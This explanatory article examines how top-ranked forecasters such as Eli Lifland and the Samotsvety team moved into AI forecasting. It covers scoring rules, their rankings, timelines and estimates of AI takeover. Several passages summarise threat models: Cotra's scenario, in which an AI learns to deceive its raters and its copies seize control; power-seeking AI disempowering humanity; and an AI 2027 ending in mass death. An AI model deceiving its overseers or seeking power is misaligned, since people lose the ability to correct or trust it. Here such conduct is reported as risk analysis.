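# Top-ranked forecasters who moved into AI forecasting, and how their estimates of AI catastrophe changed

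## Who are the top-ranked forecasters, and what do their AI risk numbers measure?

Forecasting contests ask people to put probabilities on future events (an invasion, an election, a company merger) and rank them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. Several people near the top of those rankings have since gone to work full time on artificial intelligence. A prominent example is Eli Lifland, who now works on AI forecasting. He, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere founded Samotsvety, a small team that invites forecasters mainly for their scores. The Good Judgment Project and its successor company give their most accurate forecasters the title "superforecaster". Some of the forecasters who moved into AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe far higher than the median superforecaster does. Others with similar records stayed sceptical or became less worried.

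Outsiders pay attention to these forecasters' views on AI in large part because of their records in forecasting contests. So it helps to know what those records consist of and exactly which outcomes their AI probabilities refer to.

### How contests turn forecasts into ranks

Forecasting accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, which began as a way to grade weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, it squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it didn't), then adds the squares. If a forecaster gives 70% to an event that then happens, she is off by 0.3 on "yes" and 0.3 on "no", so her score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, the figure GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives for this case. If the event had not happened, her score would have been 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

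Some researchers count only one of the two gaps. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds write the score as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same 70% forecast then scores 0.09, and the worst possible score is 1. Brier scores from different sources are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

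Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she reports 90% instead, she can expect 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, which is worse.

Because some questions are harder than others, GJ Open, the public site of Good Judgment's company, ranks forecasters by comparing them with the crowd. It takes a forecaster's average daily Brier score on a question, subtracts the median forecaster's, and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which she had a forecast standing. If she averages 0.18, the median is 0.30, and she had a forecast standing on half the days, her relative score is (0.18 − 0.30) × 0.5 = −0.06. The site adds up her relative scores over all the questions in a contest, counting any she skipped as zero, and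 the lowest total wins.

A total like this depends on how many questions a forecaster answers as well as on judgment, since someone who beats the crowd slightly on two hundred questions will finish ahead of someone who beats it by a wide margin on ten. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point. It adds that luck matters on a small set of questions, where a forecaster who is rightly less confident than the crowd will usually lose to it, even though she would win in the long run.

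The scoring rule on GJ Open and some similar sites also has a technical flaw. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", a question that can close early only if the answer is "yes". If a site averages scores over the days the question was open, a high early forecast makes up most of the score when the event comes quickly, but only a small part when the question runs its full course. Small gaps on such a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill, though large gaps are harder to dismiss.

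### The contests

Good Judgment is the oldest of the three relevant organisations. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which six teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions that would resolve within months to a year. The Good Judgment Project won, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Its successor, Good Judgment Inc, runs GJ Open and awards the superforecaster title mainly for accuracy, though GJ Open also asks for "quality comments and collegiality".

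Metaculus is a public forecasting site popular with people interested in technology. It scores forecasts using the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores ln 0.7, about −0.36, while a 1% forecast of the same event scores −4.6. This rule penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier rule, whose penalty never exceeds 2. For tournaments, Metaculus now adds up each person's "Peer scores", which measure how much better or worse they did than everyone else on the same question. The site's staff warn that scores on single questions are not very informative.

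The third contest began in 2020 as Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2022 it became INFER, run by a University of Maryland laboratory and the software firm Cultivate Labs, with seed money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2024 it moved to the RAND research institute and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). RAND has since closed the platform, leaving a read-only archive of 298 scored questions and 3,433 forecasters. Entrants forecast on geopolitics, technology and policy, and the leaderboards used a crowd-relative Brier score much like GJ Open's (INFER, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

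### Who ranked where, and when

Lifland's claim to be "number one" refers to this third platform. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* ranks him first of all time there as of 4 February 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario Lifland co-wrote, repeats the claim as of 3 April 2025. Both statements come from Lifland's team or co-authors. Because each covers only one platform at one date, they do not show that he is the best forecaster in the world, and no contest awards that title.

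Lifland's all-time rank is safer to cite than his single-season ranks, which are less clear. His entry on the Samotsvety page lists him as first in each of the first two seasons, while the team summary at the top of the same page lists the three founders as 5th, 6th and 7th in 2020.

The other standings in the table, also from Samotsvety, are the members' best results in the contests just described and in one IARPA tournament on COVID-19.

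| Forecaster | Standing, with date | Superforecaster title | Occupation listed in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 1st of all time on Foretell/INFER, February 2024 | None listed | AI alignment, writing |
| Nuño Sempere | 2nd of all time on INFER, February 2024 | None listed | Independent consultant |
| Molly Hickman | Top three of all time on INFER, January 2024 | None listed | Data analyst, Forecasting Research Institute |
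| Misha Yagudin | 3rd of all time on Foretell/INFER, September 2022 | None listed | Head of Arb Research, a research firm |
| Jared Leibowich | 1st of 7,000 in Good Judgment's "In the News 2021" | Yes | Data scientist |
| Juan Cambeiro | 1st in IARPA's FOCUS tournament on COVID-19, undated | Yes | Public-health student, analyst for Metaculus |

A ranked generalist forecaster is someone near the top of a leaderboard that covers many unrelated subjects. Such a forecaster need not be a superforecaster, as the four leaders on INFER show. Most of the team had not moved into AI work at that point. Of the sixteen members with entries on the team's page, only Lifland and Alex Lyzhov, a doctoral student in machine learning, listed AI as their main occupation.

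The founders' team, Samotsvety, led the 2021 season by a wide margin, with a relative score of −3.259 (lower is better), against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for INFER's own "Pro Forecasters". The field was small for a public website, with 152 ranked entrants in the 2020 season and 397 in 2021, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's season records.

A 2024 copy of Lifland's profile at the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows how scores on individual questions add up to such totals. Of the latest twenty questions scored there, he beat the median forecaster on thirteen and did worse on seven. He gained 0.13 points on whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 and 0.19 on whether Nvidia would buy the chip designer Arm. He lost 0.16 on the number of new H-1B work visas for large technology companies. The twenty scores add up to about −1.43, and nearly a third of that came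 from one question on whether the politician Chen Min'er would sit on the Chinese Communist Party's top committee.

Those questions all resolved within months or a few years. The longest, on antitrust suits against large technology companies, had a four-year window. Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 soon enough for the score to be useful, and nobody could ever score a correct forecast of human extinction. A high rank is still evidence of care with probabilities, but it is less certain how far that skill carries over to AI risk. AI Impacts put past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the factors associated with success in the Good Judgment data, and visa counts and AI takeover may not share a domain.

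### What the AI numbers refer to

A timeline, such as *AI 2027*, is a forecast of when AI will reach some defined capability. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) when they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Those dates alone don't give a probability of disaster, because people who expect AGI in the same year can disagree about how likely it is to go badly.

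A risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to a defined AI catastrophe happening by a given date. It is loosely called "p(doom)", and people often quote one without specifying the event or the date. The term commonly refers to one of three different events.

AI takeover means that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, permanently disempower humanity, though people might survive. Extinction means that everyone dies. This could happen through a takeover or in another way, such as a human group using AI to design a pathogen. Existential catastrophe, the broadest term, covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including takeover and, for example, a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

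A forecaster can truthfully give different numbers for AI risk without changing her beliefs, depending on the outcome and date she is asked about. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put the chance of AI takeover at 8% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. If she expects half of all takeovers to end in extinction and sees no other way AI would kill everyone, her estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is 10%. If she adds 5% for existential catastrophes from AI that don't involve a takeover, her estimate for all existential catastrophes from AI by 2100 is 25%.

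Adding a condition to the question also changes the number. Suppose she gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks that none of these disasters could happen without it. Her probability of existential catastrophe *given* AGI by 2100 is then 0.25 ÷ 0.80, or about 31%. Samotsvety's aggregates of September 2022 were 25% for takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, and 38% for existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. Because the questions differ, the gap between 25% and 38% doesn't by itself show that the team changed its mind or that its members disagreed. Forecasts from two people, or from one person at different times, can be compared as opinions only if they use the same event, date and conditions.

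### Moving into AI work, and three ways to explain the high numbers

"AI work" includes jobs at organizations with rather different outlooks. Some forecasters join research groups that study AI progress or try to make AI systems safe. Others join policy institutes that advise governments, campaign groups that press for particular laws, or companies that build AI, and some found their own start-ups. By 2025, members of the *AI 2027* team had done much of this range of work. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean had held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Lifland had worked on the robustness of AI systems and co-founded AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. Of these four, *AI 2027* gives a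 contest rank only for Lifland, and the other three are examples of the colleagues a forecaster gains by moving into AI work.

If the forecasters who moved into AI forecasting give higher risk estimates than comparable forecasters who did not, for the same event and date, there are three possible explanations. The first is learning, in which they studied the subject closely and changed their estimates because of relevant evidence or arguments. The second is absorption, in which they joined a group where high estimates are normal and raised their own by more than the group's evidence supports. The third is selection, in which people who already worry about AI are the ones who take jobs in AI risk, so the difference could exist even if nobody changed an estimate.

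These explanations can all be true at once, even of one person, but they have different implications for outsiders. To the extent that learning explains the high estimates, an outsider who hasn't done the same study has a reason to move towards them, but absorption gives no such reason. If selection is the explanation, the gap between those who moved and those who stayed mainly reflects who took the jobs, and an outsider has to examine why those who moved were worried in the first place.

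## How did Eli Lifland's estimates change as he moved into AI forecasting?

Lifland is the best documented case. In September 2022, before he worked full time on AI forecasting, he put the chance of AI takeover this century at about 35%, and he does not appear to have published a higher figure for the same event since. His timelines have changed much more. They lengthened by more than a year after the release of *AI 2027* in April 2025, then shortened by several years in 2026.

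### The 35% came before the move

Lifland competed on Foretell from its first season in 2020. Before he published his main essays on AI risk in 2022, he worked at Ought, a non-profit that built AI tools to help people do research. So he had already worked on AI when he published his estimate, but forecasting it was not yet his job.

In *Reasons I’ve been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, one of the 2022 essays, Lifland writes that he had been interested in AI risk for a while and had grown more confident that it was serious, but had hesitated to believe in fairly short timelines and high risk together. He doesn't put numbers on this change, so it could have been from 5% to 10% or from 10% to 35%. No earlier estimate of his for AI takeover seems to be public.

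The 35% comes from his review of *What We Owe The Future*, philosopher William MacAskill's book about our obligations to future generations. MacAskill had estimated the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3% in an endnote. Lifland wrote that he was 90% confident this was too low.

He later helped found Sage, the organisation behind AI Digest, and by May 2023 AI was his main occupation. Work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but evidently recorded some months before, Lifland recalls writing most of the first draft in that period, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of the year. All three worked on the scenario full time, and towards the end Lifland specialised in forecasting timelines and how fast AI would improve after automating coding. Romeo Dean worked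 part time, mainly on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The drafting seems to have started before the organisation that published the result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after he broke with OpenAI in mid-2024. (The same post calls Lifland a "superforecaster", evidently in the loose sense.)

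Lifland published his 35% estimate more than a year before the drafting of *AI 2027* began, so his colleagues can't have persuaded him to raise it to that number while working on the project. This rules out one form of absorption. The order of events fits selection better, because he already had a high estimate before he took a job in AI forecasting.

But he may have absorbed some of his concern earlier, from the wider circle of people in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. He addressed the review to them, and warned that newcomers who arrived through MacAskill's book might feel misled when they found that most people in EA groups ranked AI as the biggest risk to the long-term future. He also already knew and admired Kokotajlo's arguments. So although he made the 35% estimate before he moved into AI forecasting, he had already met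 the people and ideas of the field.

### The calculation behind the 35%

The largest input to Lifland's estimate was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith splits an AI catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives the probability that all six happen. Carlsmith first estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. Lifland kept the six steps but changed the date to 2100 and used his own probabilities.

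The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform people at tasks that matter for gaining power, make plans and act on them, and understand the world well enough for those plans to work against human opposition.

| Step | What has to happen, given the steps above | Lifland's probability | Running product | Final product if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
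| Timelines | By 2100 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 80% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 85% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive to deploy. | 75% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| High-impact failures | Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 90% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
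| Disempowerment | Their power-seeking permanently disempowers all of humanity. | 80% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Multiplying all six probabilities, 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, gives about a 35% chance of existential catastrophe. The first five, which end at the disempowerment step, give about a 37% chance of AI takeover. Lifland uses 35% for both, which makes little difference because he thinks nearly every takeover would destroy most of the future's value.

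He gives a short reason for each number. On incentives, he observes that AI systems have so far become more useful as they came closer to the APS description. On alignment difficulty, he borrows the comparison of a child having to hire an adult to run a company, and his main hope is that weaker AI systems can help work out how to align stronger ones. He thinks high-impact failures are nearly inevitable once companies deploy misaligned systems, because there would be many such systems and they would keep improving. He thinks disempowerment would then be likely because an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably do much more, although a big enough early disaster might alert people to the danger. If misaligned systems did take control, he expects that almost any goals they had would lead to a world of little value by human standards.

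The last column of the table bears on how far his estimate could have risen later. He already gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, so becoming certain of it and changing nothing else would only raise his total from 35% to about 44%. He also wrote that further thought could move his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) anywhere from 60% to 90%, and he used nearly the same number for APS systems. Applying that range to APS systems would only move his total between 26% and 39%.

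Yet he said that more reflection and discussion could leave him anywhere between 10% and 90% on takeover. In odds, that is a range from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Most of this uncertainty must lie in the steps after timelines, and moderate changes in the steps are enough to produce it. His six probabilities have a geometric mean of about 84%. Six steps of 68% each would give a total of 10%, and six of 98% would give about 90%. Two careful people could therefore differ by only ten or fifteen points on each step and reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

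His disagreement with MacAskill can be split the same way. Lifland inferred from MacAskill's endnote that MacAskill gave transformative AI about a 33% chance by 2100. If so, MacAskill's 3% implies about a 9% chance of takeover given that such AI arrives, while Lifland's numbers imply about 44%. Lifland's total is nearly twelve times as high, and more of that gap comes from how dangerous he thought the technology would be (a factor of about 4.8) than from how likely he thought it was to arrive (a factor of about 2.4).

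### How much he took from other people

Lifland called the 35% his independent impression, meaning what he believed based on the arguments before giving weight to other people's views. Most but not all of the inputs he listed are arguments.

Lifland had read all the published reviews of Carlsmith's report and found those by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Kokotajlo the most compelling. Soares put the probability of AI doom by 2070 at more than 77%, and Kokotajlo put it at 65%. Lifland's reasoning about the step from a trillion dollars of damage to total disempowerment includes Soares' point that the gap between the two is narrow. Kokotajlo had argued against treating every uncertain question as equally uncertain. He wrote that someone in 1960 might have been unsure whether battleships would beat aircraft carriers, but should have been confident that computers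 would be useful to armies.

Lifland also named an essay by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in which a company trains an AI system on many different computer tasks and rewards it when people approve of the results. The system learns that deceiving people sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Once the company has deployed many copies, the copies seize control, either to secure their reward permanently or to pursue some other goal. Lifland thought those exact events unlikely but found the scenario fairly convincing as an illustration. He was more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, but thought most of the difficulties listed in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* were real. He also recommended the replies by Paul Christiano and by DeepMind's alignment team, and remarked on how much all three agreed about.

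Finally, Lifland took his fellow forecasters' views into account. When Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report, he expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. He wrote that he had "updated some" on this, but warned that people with good judgment who had studied the question for years deserved more weight than generalists.

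This is a small amount of deference in an estimate he described as independent. He doesn't say by how many points it changed the estimate, but it can't have been the main influence because the six steps alone come to 35%. He then noted that many people he respected had lower estimates and some had much higher ones, and he kept his own.

### Timelines, one milestone at a time

Once Lifland was forecasting AI full time, he published mostly about timelines. His medians refer to three different milestones, so they don't form a single trend.

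*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* is similar but somewhat more capable. A superhuman AI researcher is more capable still. A company would rather rely on such systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI.

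| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Around the turn of 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| Before METR's report of November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland's 2030 estimate in the first row is later than many readers of *AI 2027* would guess. He told AXRP that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that the team kept them partly because moving everything a year or two later would have required a lot of rewriting. The accompanying timelines model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland chose a later date because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines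 Update*, he judged that his 2030 estimate had held up better than the model's date.

His timelines then lengthened. In April 2025 he expected the superhuman coder in 2030, and presumably the automated coder, an easier milestone, no later than that. By the turn of 2026 he expected the automated coder in early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the team's earlier model around the same time, put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before then. This period shows no sign that working among people with short timelines steadily shortened Lifland's forecasts.

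The forecast returned to mid-2030 in April 2026. Kokotajlo (2026) attributes the change mainly to METR's measurements of "time horizons", the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. The newest systems had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. If full automation were ten doublings away and the pace stayed constant, that change alone would bring it ten months closer. The team said it also deferred slightly to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner.

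By August the team had a method it liked better. It estimates how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtracts one so that "no help" counts as zero, and assumes that the resulting gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo, for example, thought that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The team combined this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on company revenue.

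Lifland then pushed his own date later, again to allow for undiscovered mistakes (though by less than before) and also because training data might become scarce. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that he gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The shift from mid-2030 to January 2030 may not reflect a change of mind, because the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. The team admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether they allowed for government slowdowns.

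Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone in August was November 2027. He and Lifland had worked together for more than two years, but their medians still differed by over two years. Lifland had also influenced Kokotajlo, who chose a longer doubling time partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought progress was slower. Lifland may still have absorbed some of the views of Kokotajlo, the project's founder, which could have narrowed a wider gap, but he had not simply adopted them.

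### The jump of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on the pace of research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure.

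Lifland and his co-authors all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland said his median for that milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The two estimates are directly comparable, and the shift of about three years in under three months is the largest in his published record.

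The team reasoned that its own model had not predicted this. Even Kokotajlo's version from August, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. In one method, the team discarded the model's existing simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, since a model that matches both numbers usually has slower growth. Several cruder extrapolations, which ignored any further acceleration, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

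A forecaster who sees something his model gave a very low probability should change his forecast a lot, as long as the observation is correct. By that standard, Lifland's jump looks like learning, because he named the evidence, it was new, and he changed his mind within days.

The quality of the evidence is harder to judge from outside. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from the published report, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anyone who relies on the public version is largely trusting METR's judgment. AI Futures also warned that it had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

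Others who took the report seriously moved less. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained that people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but was less comfortable with them in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He thought extra computing power for experiments had probably driven part of the acceleration.

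Tadepalli's main objection concerns a later milestone, AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures gave that a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli replies that METR measured progress in automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next stage, in which AI would have to master fields where data is slow to collect. The METR report gives them no reason to change their minds about that stage. This is a strong point against the broader forecast, but it has little bearing on Lifland's 2027 median for AI research itself.

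### Has his risk estimate risen too?

Lifland's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe may have changed, but he has not quantified the change. Readers could mistake two of his later public positions for a higher risk estimate.

The first is the plot of *AI 2027*, which has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. When the host of AXRP said the authors thought this ending more likely, Lifland did not object. But both endings follow the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027, so ranking them does not give a probability of takeover by 2100. He also said that the authors held different probabilities, and that they wrote a hopeful ending partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were.

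The other is his reaction to the METR report. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland said he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. His tone was much more urgent than in 2022, but he gave no probability and described the event vaguely. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use such language to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

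Shorter timelines alone would not raise his 2022 figure by much, since certainty that APS systems will arrive takes it only to 44%. They could also raise it indirectly, by leaving less time to learn how to align the technology. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that AI companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If he became certain that APS systems would arrive and also raised his estimate for alignment difficulty from 75% to 90%, his total would be about 52%. He has not published such a revision, so the only dated number for his view of AI takeover this century is the 35% from September 2022.

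## What did the Samotsvety forecasters say once they had studied AI risk together?

In September 2022, eleven Samotsvety forecasters, including Lifland, collectively put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, lower than Lifland's own 35%. Most of them had read the report behind his calculation. The five who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining the team put the chance at 14%.

### Who answered, and what they had read

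After Lifland mentioned the team's views in his review of *What We Owe The Future*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked to see the numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, separately asked the team three questions about AGI. In response, Lifland sent the team a survey and published the results without the forecasters' reasons, which they had no time to write up.

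Samotsvety's team was not a random sample of top forecasters, even before its members studied AI risk. The founders had mostly invited people who combined a very accurate record with sensible comments, usually on GJ Open and sometimes on INFER or Metaculus. They had also added some strong forecasters through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the group somewhat towards EA. In its post on the survey, Samotsvety thanks ten people besides Lifland for their forecasts, and four of the eleven were superforecasters by May 2023, according to its team page.

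The team mainly studied Carlsmith's report, which they discussed section by section over a few weekly meetings. Most members had at least read it, while those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five had some expertise in AI. A few weeks' discussion of one report is limited preparation, but Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done as much.

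| Question | All eleven | The five less engaged in EA before joining | Lowest and highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
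| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

Much of the gap between 25% and 38% comes from the wording of the questions. Dividing the 25% by the 81% chance of transformative AI gives about a 31% chance of takeover if such AI arrives, which is closer to 38%. The second question also covers catastrophes that don't involve takeover, which Lifland considered possible but less likely than takeover.

The team's 25% figure for takeover is also conditional on no other catastrophe coming first, and would be somewhat lower without that condition. One forecaster gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance by 2100 with the condition, yet nobody gave AGI more than 80% by then without it. The two terms mean nearly the same thing here, so that forecaster apparently saw about a one in five chance that some other disaster would come first.

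### How the team combined its forecasts

For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest forecast and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 25% probability is odds of 1 to 3.

Suppose five people forecast 2%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 95%. Dropping the lowest and highest leaves 10%, 25% and 50%, which are odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 1. Their product is 1/27, and their geometric mean is the cube root of that, 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. A plain average of all five forecasts would be about 36%.

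Using odds gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. A move from 1% to 2% hardly changes a plain average, but it doubles the odds, so the geometric mean treats it much like a move from 33% to 50%. The drawback is that forecasts near 0% or 100% have a very large effect on the result. Without trimming, the five invented forecasts give 30%, and changing the most pessimistic one from 95% to 99.9% raises the result to 49%. With trimming, the result is 25% in both cases.

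Trimming made little difference to the team's estimate for takeover. Lifland dropped the lowest and highest forecasts, which the published range shows were 3% and 91.5%. Including them raises the estimate only from 25% to about 27%. Trimming discards a much larger share of the forecasts in a smaller group. When Lifland applied it to the five less engaged members, only three forecasts remained.

### Earlier involvement in EA

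Lifland calculated the separate figures for the five to reduce concerns about in-group bias. Most of them had little contact with EA before joining the team, and one shared EA's outlook but didn't take part in the community.

He did not publish figures for the other six, but we can estimate them roughly if we ignore the trimming. The product of all eleven odds on takeover is (1/3)¹¹, and the product for the five is 0.163⁵, because 14% is odds of 0.163. Dividing the first by the second and taking the sixth root gives odds of 0.61 for the other six, or a probability of about 38%. The same method gives them about 53% for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. On both questions, their odds were about 3.7 times those of the five.

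The 25% summarises nine forecasts and the 14% only three. Lifland did not publish the highest and lowest forecasts among the five, so the exact answer is unknown. Depending on what they were, the full average for the six could be anywhere from about 27% to 49%. It would be at the bottom of that range only if the team's most pessimistic forecaster, at 91.5%, was one of the five, and the full averages of the two groups would then be about the same. The split is therefore suggestive, but it could disappear depending on which group that forecaster was in.

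If the gap is real, it comes mainly from different views of how dangerous advanced AI would be. The five thought transformative AI by 2100 was slightly more likely than the whole team did, though they gave a lower chance of AGI within 20 years. The same division as before implies that they put the chance of takeover once transformative AI arrives at about 16%, compared with 31% for the whole team.

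Selection would produce this pattern if people who already worry about AI are more likely to become involved in EA. But time in EA may also have exposed the six to more arguments about the danger, or to more people with high estimates. The published results don't include how anyone came to their view, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

### Did studying the report raise their estimates?

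Even the five were far more worried than most superforecasters. In a tournament held the same year, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The five put the chance of AI takeover, which is a different event, about seven times as high. That gap is bigger than the one between the five and their six teammates, so on these rough figures, earlier involvement in EA can't explain most of the difference between Samotsvety and the median superforecaster.

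This gives some support to the learning explanation, because strong forecasters with little EA background ended up at 14% after studying a detailed argument. Lifland, who knew his teammates' forecasting well, had expected them to be far more sceptical. If he was right about where they started, the reading and discussion raised their estimates a lot.

But the team published no estimates from before the reading, so any change can't be measured. The five may have been near 14% all along, and Lifland may have misjudged them.

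They were also no longer complete outsiders when they answered. Several had become more involved in EA since joining Samotsvety, and the team had discussed the report together, so members heard the arguments and each other's opinions at the same time. Some of the five may have raised their estimates because of the influence of people around them. They may also have become more involved in EA because the arguments had convinced them.

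The forecasts varied widely, which is evidence that the group didn't pull its members strongly towards a shared view. After they had discussed the same report for weeks, the highest forecast for takeover still implied odds about 350 times those of the lowest. However, Lifland has said that on a few questions the wide range came from one or two outliers at each end, while the other forecasts were relatively close together. Most of the forecasters may therefore have agreed more than the range suggests. A group can also raise all its members' estimates without making them equal.

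Lifland also ranked sources on AI risk by how much he would defer to them. He put individuals with great judgment who had spent a lot of time forecasting the subject, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, above Samotsvety's aggregates. He put Samotsvety's aggregates above an aggregate of superforecasters, though he admitted he was biased on that comparison. Next came AI experts with great judgment who had not spent long on the question, the placement he was least sure of. He gave little weight to Metaculus, where people have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions, or to surveys of AI researchers, whose answers he found incoherent.

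This ranking makes sense if study improves forecasts of AI risk. But people who spend years on the subject probably found it worrying early on, so the ranking also gives the most weight to the people most affected by selection bias.

### Shorter timelines in January 2023

Four months later the team met again, this time only to forecast when AGI would arrive. Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had asked for an updated estimate to use in a literature review.

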